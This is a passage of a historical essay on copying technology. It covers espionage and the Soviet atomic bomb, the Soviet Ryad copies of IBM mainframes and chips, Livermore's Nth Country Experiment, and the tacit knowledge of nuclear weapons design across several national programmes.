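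He also brought in leading chemists, whose advice led to new motors, replacement machinery and a workshop for drying air. Even then the uranium was not enriched enough for a bomb, and a second plant had to finish enriching it by another method. Soviet scientists first used the uranium in a test in 1951. By the time Shamberg's sources were writing, only Britain, in 1956, and France, in 1967, had mastered gaseous diffusion after the Soviet Union.

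### How much time espionage saved

After the Soviet Union collapsed, former intelligence officers such as Pavel Sudoplatov claimed that spies had been the real creators of the Soviet bomb. Khariton and Smirnov reply in *The Khariton version* that the credit belongs to the physicists. Everyone in this dispute had a reputation to protect, but Khariton's admission that the first bomb was a replica deserves particular weight because it reduced his own credit.

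Estimates of the time saved differ less than the dispute suggests. In November 1950 Gordon Dean, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission and was guessing from outside the Soviet program, said Fuchs had saved it between one and two years, according to a newspaper report headlined *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. Holloway, who had access to Soviet archives and interviewed participants, concluded that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence, which implies a saving of roughly two or three years. Shamberg cites several publications that credit the American design with saving one year.

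The one-year estimate covers the bomb's design, while Holloway's covers all the intelligence, including the reports that led Kurchatov towards methods that worked and away from others.

The project's dates also help to estimate how much time the American plans saved. A government decree of June 1946 had demanded experimental models of the bomb by September 1947, and the designers missed this date badly, even with the plans. But they had solved the design problems by January 1949, seven months before the plutonium parts were ready, so finishing sooner would not have brought the test forward by much. Without the plans, they would probably have finished after the plutonium plants and delayed the test. Their own design was ready for a test in 1951, so the plans saved two years at most if that date is a fair guide. Without the plans, that design might have been ready earlier, because work on the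 copy had delayed it, or later, because the designers had learned from the copy.

The American experience suggests that designing the bomb without plans would have taken a great deal of work. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi recalled in The Independent that the physicist Eugene Wigner had advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because its task would be too easy. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff. Their paper *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) argues that nuclear skill can be lost. In a New York Times interview reposted by the blog Common Sense Wonder (2019), Mark Kramer, who directs Cold War studies at Harvard, said that the spies had kept Soviet scientists from following false leads and had helped them more than the scientists cared to admit.

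On this evidence, espionage seems to have saved the Soviet Union one to three years, which is too little to explain the shock that the test caused in the West. According to the foreword to Shamberg's study, American planners had thought the Soviet Union was about a decade away from a usable bomb. Even by Holloway's later estimate, it would have had one by 1952 without spies. The planners had underestimated Soviet physicists, who were already doing world-class nuclear research before the war, and the country's ability to concentrate its resources on one project. In 1950 the Central Intelligence Agency estimated that as many as 460,000 people were working on the bomb project. Holloway adds that the spies' reports were useful only because Soviet physicists were advanced enough to understand them.

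### Britain after 1946

The Soviet Union had papers from the American project, while Britain had scientists who had worked at Los Alamos and come home after the war. One of them, Fuchs, became head of theoretical physics at Harwell, the British atomic research centre, in 1946 and went on sending information to Moscow until 1949. As Dennis points out, both countries were therefore drawing on Fuchs's knowledge.

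The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 cut Britain off from the American programme, though some contact survived. CIA's *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium* describes a direct link between American and British atomic intelligence staff that dated from the war and gradually became ordinary liaison between the two governments. But Britain could no longer ask Los Alamos how to solve a problem, and it had to make its own plutonium. During the war, the Americans had finished assembling the weapon in flight. The British feared that their bomb might arm itself, so they chose a slightly different design.

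Britain tested its bomb in October 1952, seven years after the end of the war and three years after the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union gave its project first claim on the resources of a much larger country and used prisoners to build the plants, so its earlier test does not show that documents are worth more than experienced people. British experience was also uneven. If Fuchs really was almost alone in knowing about both the design and the material, most of his British colleagues came home knowing much more about the design than about the material. The British authorities arrested Fuchs in early 1950, more than two years before the test.

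Dennis argues that neither country really received the Americans' tacit knowledge and that each had to reinvent it. The argument fits the Soviet plants well but is harder to judge for Britain, whose returning scientists must have brought some of that knowledge with them. The comparison doesn't show how much longer Britain would have taken without them.

### Livermore's first tests

The second American weapons laboratory, which opened at Livermore, California, in September 1952, comes closer to an experiment. Its designers had access to everything that Los Alamos had written down, and they worked for the same government under the same secrecy rules. Their first two tests, on 31 March and 11 April 1953, both failed. The first left more than half of its steel tower standing.

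Dennis takes this as evidence that documents are not enough, even for well-trained people. But Livermore was not trying to copy anything. Its founders wanted a "new ideas" laboratory, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's own history, and its first device tested a new kind of design that promised smaller and more efficient bombs. Livermore could not have learned from the Los Alamos files how to build something that Los Alamos had never built, and Dennis acknowledges that the novelty was part of the problem.

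The two failures are also weaker evidence than two independent failures would be. They came eleven days apart, and an engineer who was there recalled that the second device was only slightly different from the first, so the same mistake may have caused both. The laboratory was also very new, having opened with 75 staff and a 32-year-old director less than seven months before it fired its first device. A third test in April 1954, of a different type of weapon, produced about a tenth of the expected yield. Tri-Valley CAREs' *Before Above-Ground Testing Was Banned* (2025) dates Livermore's first success to 1 March 1955, two and a half years after the laboratory opened.

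Building an existing Los Alamos bomb from the files would have been a proper test of whether documents were enough for Livermore. The Soviet project came closer to such a test. It had poorer documents and could not consult Los Alamos, yet its copy worked the first time. The British bomb, which differed only slightly from the American one, also worked the first time. Novelty therefore seems a better explanation of Livermore's failures than missing tacit knowledge. But the Soviet designers' own bomb was also new, and it worked the first time, in 1951. By then they had built one bomb and spent about three years on the new design, so they had experience and time that Livermore lacked in the spring of 1953.

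## Soviet copies of IBM mainframes and Western chips, 1964 to 1991

In 1964 IBM announced System/360, a family of mainframes. These were the large central computers that companies and governments used for accounts, records and calculations. By the end of 1969 the Soviet Union and five of its allies had committed to copying System/360.

The Soviet engineers who copied IBM's mainframes had an advantage over Tupolev's engineers, who had to make their own drawings from captured aircraft. IBM published detailed descriptions of what its computers did, because customers needed this information to write programs. The Soviet engineers could also use their own circuits, as long as the finished computer responded to every command as IBM's did.

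### One instruction set, many programs

A computer's instruction set is the list of commands its hardware can carry out, such as adding two numbers or moving data. Two machines that share an instruction set can run the same programs, even if their circuits differ. IBM gave the whole System/360 family one instruction set, so a customer who outgrew a small model could move to a larger one without rewriting programs. Goodman (1979), in *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer*, gives the example of a railway that could track wagons with the same program at a small yard and, on a bigger computer, at a large one. By 1970 IBM had built more than 35,000 System/360s.

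The System/360's software was worth at least as much to a copier as the hardware. Goodman estimates that IBM and its customers had spent several billion dollars and tens of thousands of person-years writing it. The United States had no effective way to keep it from the Soviet bloc, because IBM had thousands of installations around the world. Several Soviet allies had legally bought small and medium System/360s, which came with software and the right to join SHARE, the main IBM users' group.

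The Soviet Union badly needed such a family of computers. It had built continental Europe's first stored-program computer in 1951, but by the mid-1960s it had many models that could not share programs. Users had to write most of their own software and maintain their own hardware, which they modified so much that even two computers of the same model might not run the same program. The CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* (1973) counted about 8,500 digital computers in use in the Soviet Union, compared with more than 100,000 in the United States.

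### Three years of argument

The Soviet government decided in stages to follow IBM, and sources date the decision differently. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, recalled that a senior official of the Academy of Sciences had leaked a plan to follow IBM almost ten years earlier, while the official history gave December 1969. Two participants, both on the winning side of the argument, later wrote detailed accounts. Victor Przhijalkovskiy, who worked on the project in Minsk and became its chief designer in 1977, wrote the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family*. V. K. Levin, who led the pilot project, wrote the museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers*.

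In 1966 the Soviet radio industry ministry asked Sergei Lebedev's institute in Moscow to plan a family of compatible computers. Lebedev had designed the BESM-6, the fastest Soviet computer of the time. His institute replied with a report of about fifty pages, in which it was sceptical of both IBM's System/360 and the idea of compatibility. Levin, in *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers*, summarises comments Lebedev wrote for him in 1967. Lebedev wanted powerful machines that people could use remotely over networks, and more minicomputers. He saw no advantage in making large and small computers compatible, because he expected them to work on different kinds of problem.

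This view was reasonable for someone who built computers for scientists, but it did not fit record-keeping, where small and large offices do much the same work. Lebedev was right about networks. Levin concedes that systems combining minicomputers with larger machines later proved much more practical than the project's cumbersome networks.

The ministry concluded that Lebedev's institute was not interested and gave the work to Levin's design bureau. The Ural family, which Bashir Rameev had designed in Penza, was the closest Soviet equivalent to the System/360. But its models were only partly compatible, and Goodman describes them as hard to program and poorly suited to data processing. Soviet factories built 325 of the machines.

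In January 1967 a commission under the mathematician A. A. Dorodnitsyn recommended System/360's architecture, meaning the instruction set and the general organisation that a programmer sees. The commission's stated purpose was to let the new computers run existing IBM programs. Przhijalkovskiy says nobody proposed an alternative, but Bodrova and Kalinov (2025), in *How IBM Won*, conclude from declassified archives that leading scientists did and that the authorities ignored them. Both accounts could be true if those proposals went to other departments. According to Bodrova and Kalinov, the leadership accepted in 1967 that its earlier efforts had failed and that the gap with the advanced countries was still growing. They blame the choice of System/360 partly on departments pursuing their own interests.

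On 30 December 1967 the party and government ordered work to begin on the new family of computers. Its official name was the Unified System, or ES from its Russian initials, but most people called it Ryad, Russian for "row" or "series".

### Rameev's case for ICL

In the late summer of 1969 Rameev, by then the deputy chief designer in charge of software, proposed switching from IBM to the British firm ICL or the German firm Siemens. Both made computers under licence from the American company RCA, which had been the first to adopt System/360's architecture. He pointed out that the European computers were already available in the Soviet Union, their technology was easier to obtain, and the Europeans were ready to help.

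Mikhail Sulim, the deputy minister who had started the project, supported him. Sulim had already negotiated with Siemens and ICL in 1966, according to *Minding the Gap*, a master's thesis on Western export controls (Cappiello, 2010). Przhijalkovskiy and others objected. They argued that the project had already prepared many documents and made agreements with allied countries, and that IBM had more advanced software, which they could realistically get despite the American embargo. In September Dorodnitsyn added to the urgency by reporting that Soviet software was roughly at the American level of 1960. In December the radio minister met Lebedev, Dorodnitsyn, the president of the Academy and others, and decided to stay with IBM. Rameev and Sulim left the project.

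Rameev's strongest argument was that ICL and Siemens would have sent people who knew how to build such machines, while the embargo kept IBM from doing so. Levin thinks this quarrel has received too much attention because the competing systems were so similar, but that does not answer Rameev's argument. Poland provides some evidence that such a partnership could work. It built the ODRA line of computers under British licence, and the CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computers* (1977) described the line as successful, though the whole Polish industry had made only about 500 computers in ten years. Levin's better objection is that a deal with ICL may never have been possible. The Soviet government did not provide the foreign currency for a licence in time, and political conflicts made relations with Western firms unreliable.

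The planners chose IBM mainly to save time and money and to lower the risk. Dorodnitsyn estimated in 1967 that the programme would cost 10 billion rubles, which the CIA converted to $13.8 billion. IBM's original cost about $5 billion. The official exchange rate makes this comparison unreliable, but it is no evidence that copying would be cheap.

### Same instructions, different circuits

Davis and Goodman called Ryad "effectively a reverse engineering" of System/360 in *The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers* (1978). A year later, Goodman more carefully described it as functional duplication. The designers reproduced IBM's instruction set and the connections between its main units, but not its components or manufacturing methods. According to Goodman, nobody had ever copied a major computer system down to its circuit components.

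Most of the Ryad models carried out instructions by microprogramming. A microprogrammed computer stores a sequence of smaller steps for each instruction, which open and close paths between its circuits. The instruction "add" looks the same to a programmer on any compatible machine, but the steps behind it depend on how that machine's circuits are connected and how fast they work.

Direct copying failed for IBM's microprograms, which were practically useless on the Soviet hardware because its circuits worked at different speeds from IBM's. System/360 used hybrid circuits, which combined separate tiny components in one package, while the Soviet machines used integrated circuits, with all the components on one piece of silicon. The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) cites some evidence that Soviet engineers tried to use IBM's microprograms anyway in the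 first model, the ES-1020, and that this may have caused its early failures. The engineers then had to write their own microprograms for every model.

The copy had to run IBM's programs, so the designers could test it by loading one. Hungarian specialists tried to run a System/360 program on an ES-1020 and failed. But the East German ES-1040 loaded an unmodified IBM operating system (the program that manages a computer's memory and devices) and ran other programs under it without trouble.

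East Germany seems to have worked more closely from the original. The CIA reported in 1977 that East German engineers had dismantled a secretly acquired IBM computer and measured and analysed its parts. They needed at least 7,000 person-years of scientific and engineering work to reach production prototypes. But American specialists who examined an ES-1040 circuit board found high-quality workmanship and no sign that it had been copied from a Western board. The computer also had three speed-enhancing features that no single IBM model combined. The East Germans had evidently understood the original well enough to change it. They also had better access than Soviet engineers to West German firms and Western components.

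Accounts differ on how many IBM machines the Soviet designers could study. The CIA believed that the Soviet Union had secretly acquired some in the mid to late 1960s, but Levin writes that programmers had to go to East Germany in 1970 to use one, and that his institute got its first IBM machine, a second-hand one, in 1971. The CIA judged that technical documents had helped the project more than the hardware had.

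The documents sometimes misled Soviet engineers. The large ES-1050 had circuit boards with 12 layers of wiring, whereas American designers typically used no more than four for a comparable board. The CIA suspected that Soviet engineers had read the many Western articles praising multilayer boards but missed the later decline in enthusiasm, which anyone working in an American factory would have heard about. Enthusiasm had declined because each extra layer made it harder to produce a board without faults.

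### Translating IBM's software

The Soviet operating systems had all the main features of IBM's. Soviet programmers kept the commands and messages in English, so some operators had to work with a dictionary.

Adapting the operating systems took about as long as IBM had needed to write them, even though the Soviet programmers already had the finished product. The CIA offers several explanations. The Soviet hardware had many small incompatibilities with IBM's. Young programmers found the work tedious and uncreative, and managers struggled to motivate them. Few people knew how to combine many separately written programs into one large system and test it, a skill that is difficult to learn by reading.

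The CIA wrote in 1980 that the programmers also did not deeply understand why IBM had organised its software as it did, and that at first they made no significant improvements to it. Przhijalkovskiy writes in *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family* that Czechoslovak and Hungarian specialists had by then produced an original operating system for the second group of Ryad machines, so the CIA's judgement may be too harsh for the project as a whole.

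Users benefited less from IBM's programs than the planners had hoped. Many of the programs needed more memory and disk storage than a typical Ryad had, and others suited American business practices that had no Soviet equivalent. In 1977 the CIA found that most of the programs in use came from the Minsk-32, an older Soviet computer, and that users had rewritten them for Ryad.

Soviet officials tried to get help from IBM itself. Its representatives visited the ministry in 1975 and 1976 and showed interest in cooperating, but the US government did not approve. The talks ended after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979.

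### Seventy factories in six countries

The Soviet Union lacked the capacity to develop the whole family alone. It designed the ES-1020 in Minsk, the ES-1030 in Yerevan and the two largest models in Moscow. East Germany developed the ES-1040, and Bulgaria built 14 plants for disk units, other equipment and computers. According to M. E. Rakovskiy, the Soviet planning official who chaired the joint commission, the project involved 20,000 scientists and engineers and 300,000 technicians and workers at 70 plants.

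The allies joined reluctantly because most had their own computer plans, and the agreements included political compromises. Hungary contributed a small computer of French design and Czechoslovakia contributed a modified design of its own, but neither machine was fully compatible with the rest.

The Soviet armed forces complicated the work further. In January 1969 the chief designers gave military inspectors control over the project, and the defence ministry required all the equipment to withstand a shock of 15 times the force of gravity. Przhijalkovskiy thinks this was a mistake because it made the computers heavier, slower to develop and more expensive, while the ministry bought no more than a fifth of them. Levin disagrees and says military standards were the best way to ensure quality. The reliability of the early machines gives his argument little support.

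### Late, scarce and unreliable

The planners wanted production to start in 1970, but it started in 1972 and stayed small for another two years. In 1971 Rakovskiy spoke of 12,000 to 15,000 computers by 1975, but the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union and its allies had built 1,701, including 1,370 in the Soviet Union.

Even that seems to have been too high. A table by Przhijalkovskiy in *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family* gives only 1,025 machines for the Soviet Union and Bulgaria together up to 1975. Production then grew to about a thousand a year, and the total reached 16,919 by the end of the programme in the 1990s. IBM had built twice as many System/360s in about six years.

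The first machines were also slower than planned. The ES-1020 carried out 15,000 to 17,000 operations a second instead of 20,000, and the ES-1030 carried out 60,000 to 70,000 instead of 100,000. Memories were typically about a quarter of the planned size. Components overheated, and dust got into the disk drives. For long periods after installation, some ES-1050s barely worked. The ES-1020 had about the same computing power as the Minsk-32 but cost nearly twice as much, so a small user had little reason to want one.

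Ryad was still a great improvement over earlier Soviet computers. Goodman describes older card readers that jammed so often they were out of use half the time, and magnetic tape so unreliable that users had to keep making spare copies. Ryad made disk storage and printers with Cyrillic letters generally available to Soviet users for the first time.

IBM introduced System/370 in 1970, two years before the first Ryads went into production. The Soviet bloc responded with a second group of models that followed System/370, then a third in the mid-1980s. The table compares four advances, using dates from Goodman, the CIA and Przhijalkovskiy.

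| Advance | IBM or another Western-market maker | Soviet copy | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computers with System/360's instruction set | 1965 | 1972 | 7 years |
| Computers modelled on System/370 | 1970 | 1977 | 7 years |
| Main memory made of chips | 1971 | about 1980 | about 9 years |
| Processor built from large logic chips | 1976 | 1988, prototype only | 12 years |

The second row makes the Soviet copy look better than it was, because machines shipped in late 1979 still lacked virtual memory, which lets a program use disk storage as if it were part of the main memory. This was System/370's most distinctive feature. The lag was longer in the last two rows, which depend directly on chips.

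### What a photograph of a chip leaves out

A chip consists of layers of patterned material on a piece of silicon. An engineer can open its case, photograph the top layer through a microscope, remove it with chemicals and photograph the next. Together, the photographs show all the transistors (the tiny switches that do the computing) and the connections between them, but not the temperatures, timings and purities the factory used. These largely determine the yield, the share of chips that work, so a factory with the right layout and a poor process may have to throw most of its chips away.

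The main Soviet chips in the first Ryads, the 155 series, were copies of Texas Instruments' 7400 series. At first their circuit diagrams were identical to the American ones, but later versions had an extra transistor. According to the CIA, this was because one transistor in the original circuit tended to switch off slowly. American manufacturers dealt with this by adding gold to exactly the right part of the chip, which required precise control over masking (marking out where each step acts on the silicon) and diffusion (letting atoms of another element seep into it). The copiers could not see these manufacturing methods, and Soviet factories apparently lacked the control they required, so the designers changed the circuit instead.

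The altered chip ran about as fast as the basic American one. Texas Instruments' high-speed version, which also used an extra transistor, ran almost twice as fast. The CIA acknowledged that the Soviet designers might have taken their circuit from an older American chip instead, but in either case it estimated that their masking and diffusion technology was five to seven years behind.

Yields were low and the armed forces had first choice of the good chips, so few were left for Ryad before 1974. The chemical industry also could not reliably supply the plastic that sealed the chips. Imported equipment eased the shortage but did not end it. By 1977 the Soviet Union had acquired Western machinery for most steps in chipmaking, some of it in breach of the embargo.

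The Polish ES-1032 shows how much the chips mattered. Its designers at Wrocław worked outside the joint programme and broke its rules by using the full range of Texas Instruments chips, including types with no Soviet equivalent. The computer ran the same instruction set as the Soviet models, but its processor, memory and data channels fitted in one cabinet, while the Soviet ES-1022 and ES-1033 needed three. It was more than twice as fast as the ES-1022, used slightly less power and was finished a year earlier.

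Przhijalkovskiy concludes that only component quality can explain the difference, since the architecture was the same. But some of the advantage came from the Polish team's larger circuit boards and different power supply, which the joint standards did not allow. The comparison is still strong evidence that Soviet designers were not the main problem. The dispute over whether to admit the ES-1032 to the family reached the highest levels of the Soviet government. Officials admitted it, but the Soviet Union did not import it.

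Soviet industry met the same obstacle when it copied smaller machines. It based its SM minicomputers on the PDP-11, from the American firm DEC, for the same reasons it had copied System/360. In 1986 the government ordered three ministries to produce about a million personal computers compatible with IBM's. The computers were designed in Minsk, where 115,780 were built by 1997. According to Przhijalkovskiy, Soviet factories could make an equivalent of only Intel's early processor, so more powerful models came only after 1990, when manufacturers could buy processors abroad.

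### IBM's other imitators

By the mid-1970s the American company Amdahl and the Japanese companies Fujitsu and Hitachi, like the Soviet bloc, were making computers that ran IBM System/370 programs. The companies hoped to win IBM's customers, who could switch to a compatible computer without rewriting their software. Goodman considered the Japanese the most successful of all the firms and countries that had made IBM-compatible computers.

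From 1976 Amdahl and Fujitsu sold fast computers whose processors used chips with 100 logic gates each (a gate is a small circuit that performs one logical step). Przhijalkovskiy notes that IBM had no such computers yet. The Soviet project followed the same architecture but had no prototype with comparable chips until 1988.

Amdahl's founder, Gene Amdahl, had also been one of System/360's chief designers at IBM, so the firm had both modern chips and someone who knew why IBM had made its choices. The Soviet project had neither, which makes it hard to say how much each was worth. The ES-1032 suggests that chips alone made a large difference, because its Polish designers had no such connection with IBM. The Western and Japanese firms also had to satisfy paying customers, while a Soviet computer plant met its plan by producing a set number of processors, whether or not anyone could use them.

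### Whether copying ruined Soviet computing

Cappiello argues that the decision of December 1967 crippled a branch of Soviet science by diverting money from original research, driving away some of the best people and tying Soviet progress to Western innovation. Cappiello cites Sulim's later verdict that of two possible paths "we chose the wrong one". But Sulim had supported Rameev's proposal in 1969, so he may have meant that the Soviet Union should have worked with ICL instead of copying IBM, not that it should have kept to its own designs.

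Some Soviet designs survived alongside Ryad. The CIA estimated that Ryad accounted for only about 17 per cent of the value of Soviet computer production in 1975. Factories kept making the BESM-6 until 1983, and Lebedev's institute developed the Elbrus line of supercomputers largely independently of Ryad.

These domestic machines also suffered from poor components. Goodman writes that slow memory and unreliable tape and disk equipment severely reduced the performance of every Soviet computer, including the BESM-6. Delays in producing the Elbrus machines led some of their intended users to ask the Ryad designers for a supercomputer instead. Choosing a Soviet instruction set over IBM's would not have raised the yield of a chip factory.

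It might, however, have let designers ask less of the factories. Copying IBM had committed them to an architecture that increasingly needed what Soviet industry was worst at making. In the late 1970s, for example, the Ryad designers wanted several hundred types of large logic chip, each in small numbers. The electronics industry refused because it could not make a profit on such small batches under the Soviet pricing system. It offered instead to produce one or a few types of microprocessor (a complete processor on one chip), which the designers could program to do different jobs. The designers rejected this because the resulting computers would not have been compatible with IBM's or with earlier Ryads. The first Ryads of the 1980s therefore used older, less powerful chips, and the more advanced models planned to follow them hardly got past the design stage.

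Nobody tried the microprocessor plan on a large computer, so it might have failed too. The ES-1130, a smaller machine finished in 1989, gives the plan some support. Its designers used 11 types of chip from a Soviet microprocessor set. It was five times as fast as the model it replaced, half the size, and needed a fifth of the power. It was also compatible with the other Ryads, which suggests that the two aims were easier to combine in a small machine.

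Copying gave Soviet users far more software than they had before, and it seems to have done less harm than the weakness of the chip industry. The best evidence for this is that the ES-1032 and the Japanese computers, which used the same architecture with good chips, worked well. The strongest criticism of the 1969 decision is that the Soviet Union passed over foreign firms that were willing to teach it. Even with their help, it would have had to learn to make the chips, and Levin points out that ICL and Siemens later fell further behind IBM.

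When the Soviet Union broke up, the Ryads' compatibility with IBM mainframes made it easy for customers to switch. By Przhijalkovskiy's account, about 1,500 users replaced their Ryads with cheap second-hand IBM mainframes, and two companies founded by former staff of the Moscow institute moved the users' old programs to the new machines.

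## Whether nuclear weapons can be built from written knowledge, 1964 to the present

Soviet engineers could learn from IBM's manuals what a mainframe had to do, but not how to make its chips. By the 1960s a newcomer to nuclear weapons was in a similar position, because scientists had published a great deal of the relevant physics since 1945, but governments forbade the few people who had built a bomb from explaining how.

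In 1964 the Livermore laboratory asked young physicists to design a nuclear bomb from published knowledge, and they succeeded. Thirty years later the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed experienced designers, compared the histories of the countries that had built bombs, and concluded that written knowledge was not enough to build one. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the Livermore physicists did not have to build the bomb they designed.

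### The Nth Country Experiment

By early 1964 four countries had tested nuclear weapons, and American analysts were trying to guess which others would follow, a question they called the Nth country problem. According to the National Security Archive (2025), the Livermore laboratory began its Nth Country Experiment that spring with David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had both just finished their doctorates. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the next year for a regular job at the laboratory.

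*Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969), a heavily censored Livermore report, describes an experiment in which three physicists had to design a bomb using only unclassified sources. The bomb was meant to give a small country real influence in foreign affairs. None of the physicists had experience with weapons. One had studied radioactive decay, another solids, and the third liquid helium. They could ask Livermore's staff for calculations and experiments, but only in writing, because the organisers wanted to prevent leaks through "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions". The staff volunteered nothing. W. J. Frank, a weapons designer who edited the experiment's reports, compared them to a New Englander who confirms that a road goes to Boston without mentioning that the traveller is heading the wrong way.

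Livermore had planned for one year, but the work took almost three. Selden found it "incredible how we kept underestimating the time". The physicists worked part-time for much of that period, and the whole effort came to about three person-years. They spent almost half of that on the final report and other paperwork, so the design itself took little more than one and a half person-years.

The laboratory's specialists then worked out what would have happened if someone had built and fired the bomb. Dobson later recalled Frank saying that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima. The National Security Archive writes that the physicists learned this only after they finished briefing officials around the country. According to the 1969 report, however, they received the results in April 1967, and the committee overseeing them baked a cake inscribed "Welcome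 to the Club".

Unlike the wartime scientists at Los Alamos, the three knew that a bomb was possible, which was Wiener's point, and could read two decades of published research. Much of that research came from Atoms for Peace, the American programme to spread civilian nuclear technology, according to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026).

### What the experiment left out

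The test existed only on paper. Frank acknowledged in the introduction to the briefings that the laboratory had ignored the first big technical problem, producing the nuclear material, and had also ruled out engineering and manufacture.

A real programme spends most of its money on what the experiment left out. An appendix to the summary report put the cost of a reactor and the plants to process its fuel at about $60 million. Running them would take several hundred people and about $10 million a year. The physicists also assumed that their imaginary country had a laboratory, explosives plants and workshops able to produce five to ten weapons a year.

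Newspapers and magazines have often overstated the result. The Guardian's headline in 2003 was "How Two Students Built an A-Bomb". The historian Alex Wellerstein objects in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* (2012) that they did not build one "in any sense of the term". Nautilus concludes from the experiment that the obstacle for other countries was the nuclear material and not know-how. That is right about the know-how needed to design a bomb, but the experiment did not test whether someone with the design and the material would have the skill to make one.

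The three physicists also had help from Livermore's experienced staff, who ran the calculations and experiments using only published techniques. Frank placed the three in the top quarter of American physics PhDs and doubted that just any three physicists could have done the same.

Frank did not think his experiment had shown that experience was unnecessary. In his introduction he recalled the post-war idea that a few sheets of paper could carry the secret of the bomb to another country. He wrote that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that most technical people thought understanding was at least as important and much harder to pass on.

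### What designers cannot write down

MacKenzie and Spinardi published their study of this harder problem in 1995, and MacKenzie reprinted it with little change in *Knowing Machines* (1996). They based the study on the wartime history of Los Alamos, the histories of later national programmes, and interviews with nearly fifty current or former staff of weapons laboratories. They held no security clearance and asked only about how designers worked.

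By then the laboratories had spent decades trying to put their knowledge into computer programs, some up to a million lines long. The designers said these programs were still only approximations. In weapons tests, a yield within 25 per cent of the prediction counted as "pretty good". Choosing which approximations to trust took judgement, which younger designers acquired by working beside older ones and seeing their own predictions fail. One designer had tried to write a secret textbook on the subject but gave up because it was "too dynamic".

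A newcomer with a suitable physics background needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully trained. Dennis writes that even at the height of the Cold War the United States had only about fifty people at this level. MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviewees gave roughly that figure for the late 1980s, but one said the number had peaked at eighty around 1976.

Factory work also depended on experience. Each weapon contained thousands of parts, and some arrived with small scratches. Discarding every scratched part would have cost too much, so the plants sent descriptions to the laboratories and asked designers to judge whether each defect mattered. In the late 1980s Livermore handled 150 to 200 such requests a month for each type of weapon. People in the weapons programme also admitted that their documents had never been exact enough "to ensure replication", and that production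 workers learned to fill the gaps.

Many of these witnesses opposed a ban on nuclear tests, so they had an interest in arguing that designers need tests to keep their judgement. But MacKenzie and Spinardi found that laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny the role of judgement, and neither did the computer specialists, who might have wanted more credit for their programs.

A more serious weakness is that nearly all of the designers had worked on compact, refined weapons, in which small errors could cause failure. Designers themselves said that cruder weapons tolerate error much better. Their testimony is therefore weak evidence about simple bombs like the one the Nth Country physicists designed.

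### Eight programmes

The history of other countries is better evidence about simpler weapons. The table uses MacKenzie and Spinardi's approximate dates. Israel has never acknowledged having nuclear weapons, so its dates are guesses.

| Country | Programme began | First test or weapon | Years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 |
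| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 |
| Israel | about 1957 | about 1968 | 11 |
| India | about 1964 | 1974 | 10 |
| South Africa | 1971 | 1979 | 8 |

Every later programme took longer than the first. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that the countries running them either learned the necessary skills from people who had them or, more often, had to reinvent them. The Soviet and British teams began with an American design but still had to redo much of the work. France seems not to have copied anyone. Its project employed more than 750 people in 1957, not counting those making plutonium, and three times as many two years later.

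The Soviet Union promised China a prototype bomb in 1957 but never delivered one. Chinese colleagues remembered the visiting Soviet weapons designers as "mute monks who would read but not speak". When the Soviet experts went home in 1960, they left behind shredded papers on the weapon, which the Chinese managed to read. China did receive a research reactor, plans for a uranium plant and training for thousands of nuclear engineers.

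The table cannot show how long the weapon alone would have taken, because all these countries also had to produce the nuclear material. The countries also differed in wealth and urgency. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede both points. They also allow that the missing knowledge might have been explicit knowledge from fields that physicists had not studied, such as metallurgy. They think the histories suggest otherwise, but admit that historians had not been looking for this distinction.

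The hydrogen bomb fits MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument about tacit knowledge less well. It is much more powerful than an atomic bomb, which it uses to set off a second kind of nuclear reaction. After the United States, four other countries went from the atomic bomb to the hydrogen bomb, and three of them did so faster than the Americans had. MacKenzie and Spinardi take this as a sign that tacit knowledge matters more for a country's first bomb than for later weapons.

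Carrigan's emphasis on training abroad is compatible with MacKenzie and Spinardi's finding that most programmes had little contact with earlier weapons designers, because the scientists whom countries sent abroad mostly trained in civilian laboratories. South Africa sent five future laboratory heads to Argonne, an American research centre, and one later led the country's Atomic Energy Board. Reactor engineers learn to handle nuclear materials and predict how they behave. MacKenzie and Spinardi consider the nuclear power industry the most important source of tacit knowledge outside the weapons programmes.

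### Pakistan, Iraq and Libya

Pakistan's case comes closest to separating the difficulty of building a weapon from the difficulty of getting the material. According to press reports that Dennis cites with some caution, China gave Pakistan blueprints for a bomb in 1982 and enough enriched uranium to make two. If so, Pakistan started with a working design and the material to use it. Dennis nevertheless thinks the gift hardly sped up the programme. American officials also said that Pakistan needed several years to master the design.

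This is better evidence for MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument than the dates in the table, though it rests on newspaper reports and unnamed officials. Nobody outside Pakistan knows how many people worked on the design or how urgently. For uranium enrichment, Pakistan had papers and also an experienced engineer, A. Q. Khan, who had learned about the technology while working with URENCO, a European enrichment company.

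By the 1970s and 1980s, companies sold much of the equipment that the first nuclear weapons programmes had to invent, and Iraq bought a good deal of it from Western firms. Its scientists also searched the open literature thoroughly and obtained computer programs relevant to weapons. The well-funded programme seems to have begun in the mid-1970s, but it had not produced a bomb when the Gulf War ended it in 1991. Inspectors found at least five designs. An American weapons designer judged them "all primitive", though each improved on the last, and one inspector suggested that the weapon might go off if it fell off a desk.

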